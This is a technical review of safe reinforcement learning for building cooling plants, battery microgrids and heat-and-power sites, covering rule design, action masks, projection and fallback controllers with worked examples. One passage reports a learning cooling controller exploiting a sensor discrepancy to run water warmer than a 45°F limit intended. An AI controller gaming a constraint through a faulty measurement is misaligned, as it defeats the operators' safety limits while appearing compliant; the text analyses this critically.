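$$t_1 \le \min\Bigl(h_3,\; 3 + \max\bigl(h_1,\ \min\bigl(l_1,\ l_1 + \tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2)\bigr)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $t_1$ is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are a mixture of measurements and values that the facility manager chose. Luo and colleagues do not say which is which, but the formula looks like a sliding schedule. Suppose $o_1$ is the outdoor temperature, and the manager wants water at 50°F ($l_1$) when it is 60°F outside ($l_2$) or cooler, and at 44°F ($h_1$) when it is 80°F outside ($h_2$) or hotter, with a straight line in between. At 70°F outside, the schedule gives 47°F. The rule allows 3 degrees more, so the limit is 50°F, and the limit never goes above a fixed ceiling $h_3$, say 52°F. A manager could express this as "stay within three degrees of the schedule and never go above 52", but the software also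 needs the four numbers that define the schedule.

A rule also needs the right units. The team found sensors that reported in different units from the constants in the constraints. If an upper limit of 45 is meant in Fahrenheit but the sensor reports Celsius, water at 45°F reads as 7, so the rule is on the list but will never block anything.

Whether learning should handle a command can depend on how far ahead the controller must predict. Under one rule, chillers could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. Software can check this with a clock, but before switching off a chiller, the controller also has to know that the remaining ones can carry the load for the next two hours. Its neural networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team used fixed rules, based on expert knowledge and past data, to choose the number of chillers, and gave the other commands to the learning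 controller. They left out the order in which the chillers start, which operators change only every few weeks to balance the chillers' running hours.

Exceptions often depend on how the plant is operating. In cold weather, some plants can cool the water without running the chillers' compressors, and different commands and constraints then apply. A rule for one mode may be meaningless or wrong in the other, so each rule has to include the mode it covers.

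Grouping rules by equipment helps when there are dozens of them. In *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids*, Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues (2026) put all the rules that concern the same device or set of devices into one unit. A rule that links two devices goes into a larger unit that contains both. They write the rules in logic that plant experts can read and audit, though they acknowledge that such work can be tedious and error-prone. Grouping also narrows the search for contradictions, because rules about different devices can conflict only if another rule or a shared quantity links them.

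A language model could write the first draft of the rules. *From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (2025) describes a system that turns a written description of a power-system problem into a mathematical formulation, then checks and repairs it before a conventional solver runs. Such checks can catch a missing variable or a malformed inequality. They are less likely to catch a well-formed rule that the operator didn't mean, so the operator still has to review the draft, preferably against real cases.

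### How the cooling controller used the rules

At one site, the controller's 12 commands included setpoints between 40 and 52°F for three chillers, the number of pumps and cooling towers to run, and the flow of water to the towers. The controller had about a minute to choose them all.

Even with only four values for each continuous command, there are about 10 million combinations. The program built the combinations one command at a time and dropped values as soon as they broke an action constraint, which left about 100,000 candidates. Most of these were close to the current settings, and a few were further away.

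For each candidate, ten neural networks predicted the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest reading of each constrained sensor during that time. The networks had the same design but started from different random weights and received the training data in a different order, so their predictions tended to differ most in unfamiliar conditions. For an upper limit $u$, the controller kept a candidate $a$ only if

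$$\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean of the ten predictions, $\sigma_c$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the margin. The team used $\alpha = 1$. Before ranking the remaining candidates by predicted power use, the controller added one standard deviation to that prediction too.

Take four candidates with invented numbers and a limit of 45°F on the supply water:

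| Candidate | Predicted peak temperature (°F) | With margin (°F) | Predicted power (kW) | With margin (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 ± 0.3 | 44.5 | 410 ± 10 | 420 |
| B | 44.7 ± 0.5 | 45.2 | 380 ± 10 | 390 |
| C | 43.6 ± 0.4 | 44.0 | 395 ± 40 | 435 |
| D | 45.3 ± 0.1 | 45.4 | 370 ± 5 | 375 |

The controller drops D because its predicted power is over the limit, and drops B because its prediction is over the limit once the margin is added. Of the other two, C has the lower predicted power, but the networks' predictions for it vary widely, so the controller chooses A. In 5% of decisions the controller explored instead, and variation between the predictions then counted in a candidate's favour, which would make C more likely to be chosen. Exploration still stayed within the rules, as far as the networks could predict.

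A margin of one standard deviation is modest. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the networks' predictions, a candidate at the edge of the filter would break the limit about 16% of the time. All ten networks also learned from the same data, so their predictions could be close together and still wrong.

Early versions of the networks had a more basic fault in that their predictions hardly depended on the commands. Many commands never changed in the data recorded under the sequence of operations, so a network could fit that data well from the plant's state alone. Such a network predicts much the same temperature for every candidate, so the filter passes nearly all of them or nearly none.

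Besides informing the limits, the experts helped the team collect a few dozen relationships that a good model should reproduce, such as the extra power that a second chiller uses when the building needs little cooling. The team then changed one command at a time and checked whether the model's prediction moved as expected. The combined score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve the score, the team selected the networks' inputs by hand and trained the networks only on data from the learning controller's own operation, even though the sequence of operations had produced about ten times as much.

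### Two three-month trials

The university's plant cooled several buildings, and the commercial site had a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial ran for three months. Control alternated daily between the learning controller and the sequence of operations, so that both ran in similar weather and under similar patterns of use. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each handover, compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and averaged the differences.

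In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) attributes the 9% energy saving to the university and the 13% saving to the commercial site, based on the order in which the original paper introduces the two sites. The savings were largest in cool weather and at low load. On hot, busy days the equipment runs close to capacity, so a controller has fewer choices.

The team had tuned the sequence of operations before the trials, so savings over an ordinary, untuned plant might be larger. But engineers also watched the learning controller closely, fixed its software and revised its rules during the trials, which is more attention than most building owners could expect. Rawat considers the work two field experiments rather than a broad rollout.

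Evidence from working plants is still fairly scarce. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than this evidence, and warns that simplified assumptions about load or occupancy inflate simulation results. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites one later field result, a saving of 14–21% in a production data centre.

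The trials cannot show how much any particular rule increased energy use. To measure this, the team would have had to run two versions of the controller side by side long enough for both to meet the same range of conditions, and three months was too short.

### Conflicting rules and rules that were too tight

In some five-minute steps, the controller produced no command because the filters had removed every candidate. This was how the team discovered that some of its constraints contradicted each other.

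Reasonable rules can conflict, as an invented case shows. One rule caps a chiller's setpoint at 44°F whenever the humidity is high. Another says the setpoint may not move by more than 1 degree per step. If the setpoint is at 46°F when the humidity rises, the cap requires 44°F or less, but the step limit requires at least 45°F. The rules might work for months before this happens, and reading them one at a time would not reveal the problem. An exception that gives the setpoint two steps to reach a new cap would fix it. The battery rules in *Enhancing Microgrid Reliability with Human-in-the-Loop Safe Reinforcement Learning* can also conflict, because they rule out all three actions when low charge coincides with a power shortage.

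When the cooling controller had no permitted command, it returned control to the sequence of operations. A conflict between rules therefore reduced energy savings but did not leave the plant without a controller. This fallback requires a working conventional controller. Luo and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

An engineer can look for conflicts between rules in advance by counting the commands that the rules would permit in each recorded state of the plant. A count of zero suggests a conflict, and a very low count suggests that one is close. Dropping rules one at a time then shows which of them clash. A program that tries only a sample of values can miss a narrow permitted range, so a count of zero does not quite prove a conflict.

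Operators can also decide beforehand which rule should give way. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a study based on an Australian university, uses expert knowledge to rank violations by seriousness. The controller receives a large negative reward until it meets the constraints in that order, and power consumption comes last. The study calls its most important constraints hard, but it enforces them through the reward, so the safety is learned. The same ranking could tell a blocking program which rule to relax first. The plant still needs a fallback controller for rules that should never give way.

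Rules can also be too tight without contradicting each other. The cooling team regularly compared the learning controller's decisions with those of the conventional program (the sequence of operations). Several times, the conventional program had used a command that the learning controller would also have chosen if the rules had not forbidden it. Some observation constraints were so tight that both controllers broke them. The team worked with Trane to relax these rules.

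Checking the rules against past operating records could have caught many of these cases before the trials. A year of five-minute records contains about 105,000 states, and software can test the rules on each one. If the old controller broke a proposed rule in 8% of them, either the rule is too tight or the plant has been running badly, and someone who knows the plant has to judge which. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, proposes a later step called *shadow mode*. The new controller receives live measurements and computes commands, but the software only logs them and compares them with the existing system's commands. This shows which commands the rules would have blocked, but not how the allowed commands would have affected the plant.

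A replay is much worse at finding missing rules. The old records contain only what the old controller did, so if it never ran the pumps at a certain combination of speeds, the records can't show that the combination is harmful. The mistaken rules that Luo and colleagues describe were all too strict, perhaps partly because of how the researchers looked for mistakes. A rule that is too strict leaves an empty list of commands or visibly lowers efficiency, while one that is too loose or missing may show up only as better energy savings until something goes wrong. To find loose or missing rules, the manager has to look at what the new controller is doing, especially at commands the old one never used.

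### When the sensor is wrong

A rule about a measurement also depends on the sensor that takes it. At one of the cooling sites, the 45°F limit applied to a sensor in the common supply pipe, while each chiller followed its own sensor. The sensors were close enough together that they should have read about the same, but a chiller's sensor sometimes read 2 degrees higher. The learning controller found that it could set a chiller to 47°F and still get a reading of 45°F in the pipe.

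Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, which it was if the chiller's sensor had drifted. But if the pipe's sensor was reading 2 degrees too low, the water was really at 47°F and the rule was failing without anyone noticing. The two readings cannot show which sensor was wrong, so someone has to check the sensors against an accurate thermometer.

Recalibrating a sensor also causes problems. When a chiller sensor reads 2 degrees high, a setpoint of 47°F produces water at 45°F. After technicians correct the sensor, the same setpoint produces water at 47°F, but the networks have learned the old relationship and may keep choosing that setpoint until retraining corrects it. Anyone who recalibrates a sensor should therefore tell the people who maintain the controller.

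The team also found missing readings, stuck sensors and physically impossible values. Automatic checks caught many of these during operation, and the software could fill short gaps with recent readings. The engineers found other faults only when they looked closely at poor performance or at cases where the plant had dropped the learning controller. The team made a checklist of the problems from the first site, which made the review at the second site much quicker.

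### Who may change a rule

Luo and colleagues do not describe a formal approval process. The developers usually noticed that something was wrong and traced it to particular constraints, then worked out with Trane and the facility manager which of those were necessary. Facility managers had chosen some of the constraint values. The learning controller could not change the constraints, because they were part of the facility configuration and daily retraining changed only the networks.

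That division of work is reasonable, but a permanent installation should make it explicit. Developers who are judged on energy savings have a reason to see a tight rule as a mistake. They are well placed to propose a change, but the person responsible for the plant should approve it. If the rule comes from an equipment rating, the manufacturer may also need to agree.

Each rule also needs a recorded reason. Two years later, an engineer who finds that a 45°F limit increases energy use will want to know whether it protects equipment in the clinic or was just a round number someone suggested in a meeting. Without that record, the engineer must either guess or leave the limit in place.

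After any change, the engineer should rerun the conflict check and the replay, because tightening a rule can create a new conflict. Although loosening a rule can't create a conflict, it lets the controller run the plant in conditions where nobody has yet tested whether the remaining rules are enough.

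## Forbidding actions outright in a battery controller

Once an operator and an engineer have agreed on a rule, the most direct way to enforce it is to remove the forbidden actions from the controller's choices. An *action mask* does this at every decision by marking each action as permitted or forbidden in the current situation. The controller then chooses only among the permitted actions.

A battery that can only charge, discharge or idle is about the simplest case to control. *Enhancing Microgrid Reliability with Human-in-the-Loop Safe Reinforcement Learning* is a useful example because it prints the rules and equations for its community microgrid controller in full. The controller has only four rules, but they cause a surprising number of problems.

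### Four rules for one battery

Bui and colleagues ban an action by setting its Q-value to minus infinity, so the controller will not pick it when choosing the action with the highest Q-value, as long as another is available.

| Situation | When the rule applies | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Charge at or below 10% | Grid-connected and islanded | Discharging |
| Charge at or above 90% | Grid-connected and islanded | Charging |
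| Microgrid short of power | Islanded only | Charging, idling |
| Microgrid has surplus power | Islanded only | Discharging, idling |

The rules on shortage and surplus make the battery help balance the islanded microgrid.

The paper's text swaps the two bans that depend on the battery's charge level. It prohibits charging at 10% and discharging at 90%, while the tables prohibit discharging at 10% and charging at 90%. The program probably followed the tables, because the published schedule has the battery charging to its maximum and then discharging to its minimum. An engineer who followed the text would build a controller that lets a battery at 10% keep discharging but never recharge.

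Bui and colleagues present the bans as the result of human monitoring, but each one is a fixed condition on the charge or the power balance, so software can apply it without a person monitoring. The paper doesn't explain who wrote the rules or how.

The following difficulties emerged from working through the printed rules and equations by hand. Bui and colleagues do not discuss them, and their program may well avoid some of them.

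### When the rules leave nothing to choose

Combining the rules gives the actions that remain in islanded operation:

| Charge | Microgrid short of power | Microgrid has surplus power |
|---|---|---|
| At or below 10% | None | Charge |
| Between 10% and 90% | Discharge | Charge |
| At or above 90% | Discharge | None |

At 10% charge in a shortage, the charge floor forbids discharging and the shortage rule forbids everything else, so the controller has no permitted action. The same happens at 90% with a surplus. Both cases are realistic, since a long outage will drain the battery while people still want power, and a sunny day can fill it while the panels keep producing.

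In the other cases, exactly one action remains. So whenever the islanded microgrid is out of balance, the rules, not the learned policy, determine what the battery does. The policy can't hold back energy during a mild afternoon shortage for a worse one at night. Learning can still affect how much energy the battery holds when an outage begins, but not how the battery uses it afterwards.

The paper does not define "shortage", and how often this matters depends on the definition. The test microgrid has a diesel generator that can supply up to 100 kWh an hour at $0.50 per kWh. If a shortage means that demand exceeds wind and solar output, the rule makes the battery discharge even when the generator could cover the gap. If it means that demand exceeds what wind, solar and the generator can supply together, the rule applies much less often.

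Another problem with the surplus rule is that the paper's power-balance equation lets the microgrid cut demand but has no term for discarding surplus generation. If the microgrid is islanded, the battery is full, the generator is off and renewable output exceeds demand, the equation balances only if the amount of demand cut is negative. On real equipment, the operator would turn down the solar panels or wind turbines. The model needs a variable for this before idling with a full battery can be a valid choice.

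In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events*, Wu, Chiu and colleagues (2026) avoid the conflict in a shortage. They simulate a microgrid with five batteries during typhoon outages. Their bans apply only at the charge limits, and the program cuts whatever demand the batteries, solar panels and generators cannot meet. A battery at its minimum charge can therefore idle during a shortage, so the controller always has a permitted action, although customers still lose power.

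### What minus infinity does during training

Each Q-update uses the value of the best action in the next state. An advantage of putting the bans in the table is that a banned action in that state usually does no harm. Its value is minus infinity, so it is never chosen as the best action, and the controller values the state by the best action the rules allow.

If the rules ban every action in the next state, the best value there is minus infinity, and the new estimate for the action that led there becomes minus infinity too. Suppose the microgrid is short of power for several hours and each discharge lowers the charge by 20 percentage points, from 50% to 30% and then to 10%. At 10% the rules ban every action, so the estimate for discharging at 30% becomes minus infinity. Discharging was the only permitted action at 30% in a shortage, so no usable action remains there either. The next time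 the battery goes from 50% to 30% in a shortage, the estimate for discharging at 50% also becomes minus infinity. Enough long shortages in training could leave the controller without a usable estimate for a shortage at any level of charge.

The controller still has to choose an action, but all three are tied at minus infinity. Many programs settle a tie by taking the first item in the list. The paper lists discharging first, so such a program would discharge a battery that was already at its floor.

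Spreading a ban backwards could help if the ban came from a real catastrophe, because the controller would then avoid actions that lead there several steps later. Here the ban would come from two contradictory rules. One unlucky hour would also be enough to ban an action permanently, because no finite reward can raise an entry from minus infinity.

Random exploration causes a different problem, because the paper's equation for it does not exclude banned actions. At the start of training, when every choice is random, two thirds of decisions made during a shortage with the battery half full would break a rule. These violations disappear as exploration tapers off, so they need not affect the finished policy. However, the paper's listing of the algorithm runs the safety check after carrying out the action. This order is harmless in a simulation, but on a real battery the check would come too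 late to prevent a violation.

If exploration draws a banned action, the program tries to update an entry that is already minus infinity. The printed update subtracts the old entry from the new estimate and adds part of the difference back to the old entry. This adds plus infinity to minus infinity, which is undefined, so the computer stores the result as "not a number". When asked for the position of the largest value, the Python library NumPy returns the position of such an entry, so the controller could choose the banned action even when it is not exploring.

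Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, write the update in a form that avoids most of this:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A(s')} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $A(s')$ is the set of permitted actions in the next state. For finite entries, the only change from the usual update is that the maximum is taken over permitted actions. An entry at minus infinity stays there as long as $\alpha$ is below 1 and the new estimate is finite. Writing the permitted set into the formula also removes the need to store infinities. The formula works only if the next state has at least one permitted action, so it does not resolve conflicting rules.

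### Why the current charge is not enough

The ban on discharging takes effect only when the charge has fallen to 10%. At 50% the ban does not apply, and whether the battery ends the hour above its minimum charge depends on how much energy it is allowed to deliver.

The paper sets this limit at the stored energy times the efficiency. It gives no figure for efficiency, so assume 95%. A 100 kWh battery at 50% may then deliver

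$$0.50 \times 100 \times 0.95 = 47.5 \text{ kWh}$$

To deliver 47.5 kWh at 95% efficiency, the battery uses up 50 kWh of stored energy, which is everything it has. The controller has followed the ban in the table exactly, and the battery is empty. To keep 10% in reserve, the limit has to count only the energy above the floor:

$$(0.50 - 0.10) \times 100 \times 0.95 = 38 \text{ kWh}$$

That uses 40 kWh of stored energy and leaves the battery at 10%. The charging limit has the same fault. It would let the battery take in 52.6 kWh and reach 100%, but the battery can take in only 42.1 kWh if it is to stop at 90%.

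Bui and colleagues state the reserve in a separate equation, which requires the charge to stay between its minimum and maximum at all times. A program that enforced all the equations together would not empty the battery. But the paper does not explain how the program enforces this equation, and neither the table of bans nor the discharge limit does so. Including the reserve in the discharge limit would make it clear that the reserve is enforced.

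In Wu and colleagues' microgrid, software calculates every 15 minutes how much power each battery could take or supply without leaving its permitted charge range of 10% to 90%. For example, a 6 MWh battery at 12% charge, with a maximum power of 2 MW, has 0.12 MWh above its floor. Over the next 15 minutes it can supply at most 0.48 MW, although it can still charge at the full 2 MW. The policy outputs a number between −1 and 1, and the software maps that scale onto the permitted range, so that every output is a permitted command. In this example, −1 means discharging at 0.48 MW and 1 means charging at 2 MW. The meaning of an output therefore depends on the battery's charge. An output of 0 means charging at 0.76 MW here, but idling when the battery is half full. The policy also receives the charge as an input, so it can learn to allow for this.

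These limits are only as accurate as the figures used to calculate them. If the battery in the community microgrid were 90% efficient rather than 95%, delivering 38 kWh would use 42.2 kWh and leave it at 7.8% charge. A battery can also run short of power before it runs short of energy. *Microgrid Operation Control with State-of-Charge-Dependent Storage Power Constraints* (2025) simulates a conventional predictive controller for a battery that can deliver or absorb less power as it nears empty or full. When the controller did not account for this, it repeatedly broke the power limits near both ends of the battery's charge range, and the worst violation would have shut the microgrid down.

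Most large batteries have some built-in protection. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) describes the battery management system as the component responsible for safety, which would block a harmful command from the controller. The design in that paper still limits each command beforehand, so that the controller learns within the range the battery can follow. A battery management system also protects the battery rather than the customers' power supply. If the operator wants to hold back 10% for an outage and the cells can safely go down to 5%, the battery management system would allow discharge below 10%.

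### Repairing the controller

The controller should apply the mask before it chooses an action, including when it explores. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this for a controller with Q-values. When the controller explores, it picks at random from the permitted actions. Otherwise, it picks the permitted action with the highest Q-value. When it updates its Q-values, it considers only the actions permitted in the next state.

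Kalweit and colleagues show why training a controller without any rules and adding the mask at the end can give a poor policy. Suppose selling energy now earns $2 and selling it in the evening would earn $3, but the evening sale would break the reserve rule, and the best permitted alternative by then earns $1. A controller trained without the rule waits for the $3, but the mask blocks the sale and it earns only $1. If the rule is applied during training, the controller learns that waiting is worth only $1, so it sells now for $2.

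The effect was much larger in their experiments on simulated motorway driving. The controller given the rules only after training did not change lanes in any run, while the one trained with the rules drove close to its target speed and broke none of them. Training with the rules can also be faster than ordinary Q-learning with a reward of minus infinity for entering a forbidden state. In small artificial problems, it needed 25% fewer samples when there was one tempting but forbidden route, and up to 90% fewer when there were ten.

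The mask should also check the state an action would lead to. For the battery, it should forbid any discharge that would leave the charge below 10%. This rule should apply only to discharging, because forbidding every action that ends below 10% would also stop a battery at 8% from idling or charging slowly to 9%.

If the battery starts at or above its floor and this test blocks every action that would take it below, then it is still at or above the floor after one step, and by the same reasoning after every later step. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) uses this argument for a fixed energy budget, where the mask blocks any action that needs more energy than remains. The guarantee holds for any policy, however badly trained, provided that the meter and the efficiency figure are right, whereas a Lagrange multiplier gives no such guarantee. A real battery also loses a little charge while idle,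 so the operator should set the floor slightly higher than necessary.

Krasowski and colleagues set a stricter general requirement, under which an action is safe only if every state it could lead to is within the limits and has at least one safe action available. Under the community microgrid's rules, discharging to 10% in a shortage would fail this test, because there might be no permitted action in the next hour. The rules already forbid every other action in a shortage, so the stricter test would only make the deadlock happen earlier unless the contradiction between the rules were removed first.

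One way to keep the rules from forbidding every action is to rank them. The program applies them in order of importance and skips any rule that would leave no action. However, ranking the four rules as they stand is not enough. At 10% charge in a shortage, the floor forbids discharging, which leaves idling and charging. The shortage rule would forbid both, so the program skips the whole rule, and the battery can then charge while customers are losing power.

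The shortage rule really contains two bans of different importance, and the program should treat them separately. So should it with the surplus rule. A workable order might be:

1. Never discharge below 10% or charge above 90%.
2. Never charge in a shortage or discharge in a surplus.
3. Do not idle in a shortage or a surplus.

At 10% charge in a shortage, the first rule removes discharging and the second removes charging. The third would remove idling, the only action left, so the program skips that rule and the battery idles. The battery also idles at 90% charge in a surplus, because the first two rules again leave only idling.

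This order is right only if the floor matters more than the shortage, which is for the operator to decide. If the floor protects the cells, the controller should probably never cross it. If the floor keeps energy in reserve for emergencies, the operator may want to use that energy when there is a shortage during an outage. The operator can therefore set two floors, a higher one that the controller may cross in an emergency and a lower one that it may not cross at all.

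Finally, the controller needs a default action for unforeseen situations, such as a missing meter reading. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a simulated spacecraft, ends the run when no permitted action remains. A battery in service can't do that. Kalweit and colleagues had an easy default in their driving task, because staying in lane was always safe, and they gave safety priority over the rule about keeping right. The cooling controller of Luo and colleagues handed control back to the conventional program. A battery's natural default is to idle, which is safe for the battery but can harm customers, so the microgrid's own software must be able to cut demand or turn down generation when the battery idles.

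### Masks for policies that use probabilities

Many newer controllers use a neural network instead of a Q-table to score each action, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The mask sets a forbidden action's score to minus infinity just before the softmax step, which makes its probability exactly zero. Minus infinity causes much less trouble here than in a Q-table, because the program uses it for one decision and never stores it as a value to learn from.

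Some programs use a very large negative number instead of minus infinity. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives −100 million as a common choice, which makes a forbidden action's probability effectively zero. This fails when the rules forbid every action. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so lowering them all by the same amount has no effect, and the controller picks a forbidden action without an error message. With minus infinity, the calculation fails visibly. In either case, the program should check that at least one action is allowed.

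Masks also make training simpler. The grid controller in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) cannot open a line that is already open or push a generator past its rating, so its designers did not need to penalize these actions in the reward. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) compares masks with penalties in a game. Masks kept working well as the number of invalid actions grew, while controllers trained with penalties sometimes had difficulty getting even their first reward.

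### What the microgrid study tested

Bui and colleagues report that the reward rises during training and then levels off. They also give a schedule for one day, in which the battery charges when electricity is cheap and discharges when it is expensive, and supply matches demand in every hour. The schedule includes trading with the main grid, so it is for grid-connected operation.

The paper also concludes that the controller significantly reduces the penalties for cutting off demand, particularly in islanded operation, and that human guidance improves both economic performance and resilience. But it shows no islanded schedule and doesn't report how much demand was cut off. It also includes no run without the rules, so readers can't tell whether the rules prevented any violations, reduced profit or changed the policy at all. On a problem this small, the reward would be expected to level off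 even with ordinary Q-learning.

*Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage* (Chen, Kuo and Ou, 2026) made the missing comparison on a different simulated battery, which holds 10 MWh and trades at New York electricity prices. Each hour, the policy chooses among 21 levels of charging and discharging. The mask keeps the charge between 2% and 98%, reduces the maximum power as the battery ages, and limits how much the power can change from one hour to the next. If a forbidden command still gets through, a second layer replaces it with a permitted one.

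Chen and colleagues trained five policies and tested each on 20 two-week periods from spring 2020, switching off different layers without changing the policies.

| Layers in use | Forbidden requests per policy | Violations of the limit on power changes | Average profit per two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and replacement | 0 | 0 | $18.04 |
| Replacement only | 2,259 | 0 | $17.28 |
| Neither | 2,257 | 23 | $14.31 |

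Without the mask, about a third of each policy's 6,720 decisions were requests for forbidden actions. The policies had not learned the limits, as one would expect if they trained with the mask on. A masked action never runs, so training gives the policy no reason to avoid it. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* reports that controllers in a game still behaved usefully after the mask was removed, but that is a much weaker standard than keeping within a battery's limits. A plant owner should assume that a policy trained behind a mask is unsafe without it.

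This was a fairly easy test of the charge limits. With every layer on, the battery moved only about 2.2 MWh in two weeks, roughly a fifth of its capacity, because prices varied too little to make trading worthwhile. Chen and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee, and a conventional predictive controller with the same forecasts earned more, at $22.94. But their comparison separates the mask's effect from the policy's. While the mask was on, the replacement layer was never needed.

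## Replacing a forbidden action with a permitted one

An action mask removes forbidden actions from a list, but many commands in energy systems, such as a boiler's output or a battery's power, are continuous and can't be listed. If a limit applies to a single device, software can rescale the policy's output to the permitted range, as Wu and colleagues did for their batteries. This is harder when a limit links several devices, because the permitted range for each depends on what the others do.

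Another option is to let the policy propose any command and have software replace the ones that break a rule. The software can substitute the closest permitted command, which is called *projection*, or follow a simple backup rule that engineers know to be safe.

### The closest permitted command

Projection solves a small optimization problem at every step:

$$a^{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a \in A(s)} \|a - \tilde{a}\|^2$$

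Here $\tilde{a}$ is the proposed command and $A(s)$ is the set of commands permitted in the current state. Suppose two batteries share a connection that can carry 100 kW, and the policy proposes to discharge them at 80 and 60 kW. The total exceeds the limit by 40 kW, and the closest permitted pair is 60 and 40 kW. The squared distance is 20² + 20² = 800, whereas taking all 40 kW from the second battery would give 1,600.

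The permitted command closest to the forbidden one can earn less than another permitted command. Suppose the first battery earns 10 cents per kWh and the second earns 6 because it wears out faster. An hour at the closest command, 60 and 40 kW, earns $8.40. An hour at 80 and 20 kW is also permitted and earns $9.20.

The amount of computation projection needs depends on the form of the limits. In *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026), each limit concerns one device, a heat pump or an electric car, so projection only clips one number. Suppose a car needs 20 kWh before it leaves, charges at up to 6 kW and has three hours left after the current one. Those three hours can supply at most 18 kWh, so if the command for the current hour were below 2 kW, software would raise it to 2 kW.

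When the limits on several commands are linear, finding the replacement action is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. Devices that must either be off or run above a minimum output add on/off variables, which slow the solution. Approximating the solver saves time but weakens the guarantee that the replacement is permitted. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a projection layer that still left voltage violations of up to 0.0104 times the nominal value, and conclude that such a layer needs a fallback.

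Projection, like masking, cannot select an action when the rules forbid all of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) guards against this much as Krasowski and colleagues do, by requiring every permitted action to leave a safe way to continue.

### A fallback rule

A fallback rule requires only a test that each proposed action passes or fails. The test can be a formula, a model fitted to data, or a simulation of the next step, as in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. Because it needs no solver, a fallback rule usually takes less computation than methods that use one.

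Replacement discards the whole proposed action even if it is only 1 kW over the limit. It also cannot enforce an exact equality, such as heat production matching demand, because a proposed action would almost never match exactly. Engineers have to allow a tolerance, while projection can target the equality itself.

### What the policy learns from a changed command

If training treats the correction as part of the plant, the policy learns what reward each proposal earns after correction. For example, proposals of (80, 60) kW and (100, 80) kW are both corrected to (60, 40) kW and earn the same reward, so training does not favor the one nearer the limit. Like a policy trained with a mask, the resulting policy may be unsafe without the correction.

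Penalizing a controller when its action needs correction encourages it to choose permitted actions itself. In *Optimal Management of Grid-Interactive Efficient Buildings via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Huo, Liu and colleagues (2024) project a building's cooling command onto a permitted range and subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to how far the command moved. They acknowledge that this can lower the reward from the building's actual goals, energy cost and comfort.

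### Three methods in a simulated heat and power plant

Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues compared these approaches in *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (2022), using a simulated site that supplies electricity and heat. The site has wind and solar power, a 2 MW gas boiler, a 1 MW heat pump, a gas-fired combined heat and power (CHP) unit, a battery and a hot-water store.

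The controller sets the equipment every 15 minutes. The grid connection is large enough to balance the electricity, so the difficult constraint is heat. Heat production, counting heat that enters or leaves the store, has to match demand to within 15%, a tolerance the team concedes is relatively high. Models fitted to past data predict how much heat each command will produce.

The team proposed two methods. *SafeFallback* replaces a rejected command with one set by a priority rule, under which the CHP unit covers as much of the heat demand as it can and the boiler covers the rest. If demand is below the CHP unit's minimum output, the boiler runs alone. The program then stores two experiences: the fallback command with its reward, and the rejected command with the same reward minus a penalty. The second experience is partly fictional because the rejected command never ran, but it teaches the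 policy to avoid proposing such commands.

*GiveSafe* penalizes a rejected command, leaves the plant as it is and takes another from the policy until one passes, so it needs no fallback rule. The published procedure sets no limit on the number of attempts.

The team compared both methods with unconstrained learning and with OptLayer, a projection method that Pham and colleagues developed for robots. Each controller's score combined energy costs with the mismatch between heat production and demand. The team reported this score as *utility*, a percentage of the trained unconstrained controller's performance. A utility of 94.6% means a combined cost about 6% above that benchmark, and 35.5% means almost three times the benchmark.

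| Method | Utility before training | Utility after training | Heat mismatch before | Heat mismatch after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 35.5% | 100% | 146.0% | 21.0% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| OptLayer (projection) | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |

These are averages of five runs. The abstract compares SafeFallback's final 102.9% with the 100% for unconstrained learning but omits OptLayer's 104.0%. OptLayer, the projection method, therefore started below both new methods and finished above them. Its lead over SafeFallback is only about one percentage point, and the results table doesn't give the spread between runs. The team also tuned the learning settings separately for the unconstrained controller, which could explain some of its deficit.

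OptLayer may have started low because an untrained policy proposes random commands, and the closest permitted command usually leaves every device running a little, whether or not that is economical. OptLayer also used simpler equations for the heat balance because its solver could not use the fitted models. The team attributes the initial mismatch of 15.6%, just over the limit, to these equations and the solver.

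SafeFallback's mismatch rose from 7.0% to 10.1% during training. Heat costs money to produce, so a policy that learns to save money will use some of the tolerance the rule allows to produce less heat.

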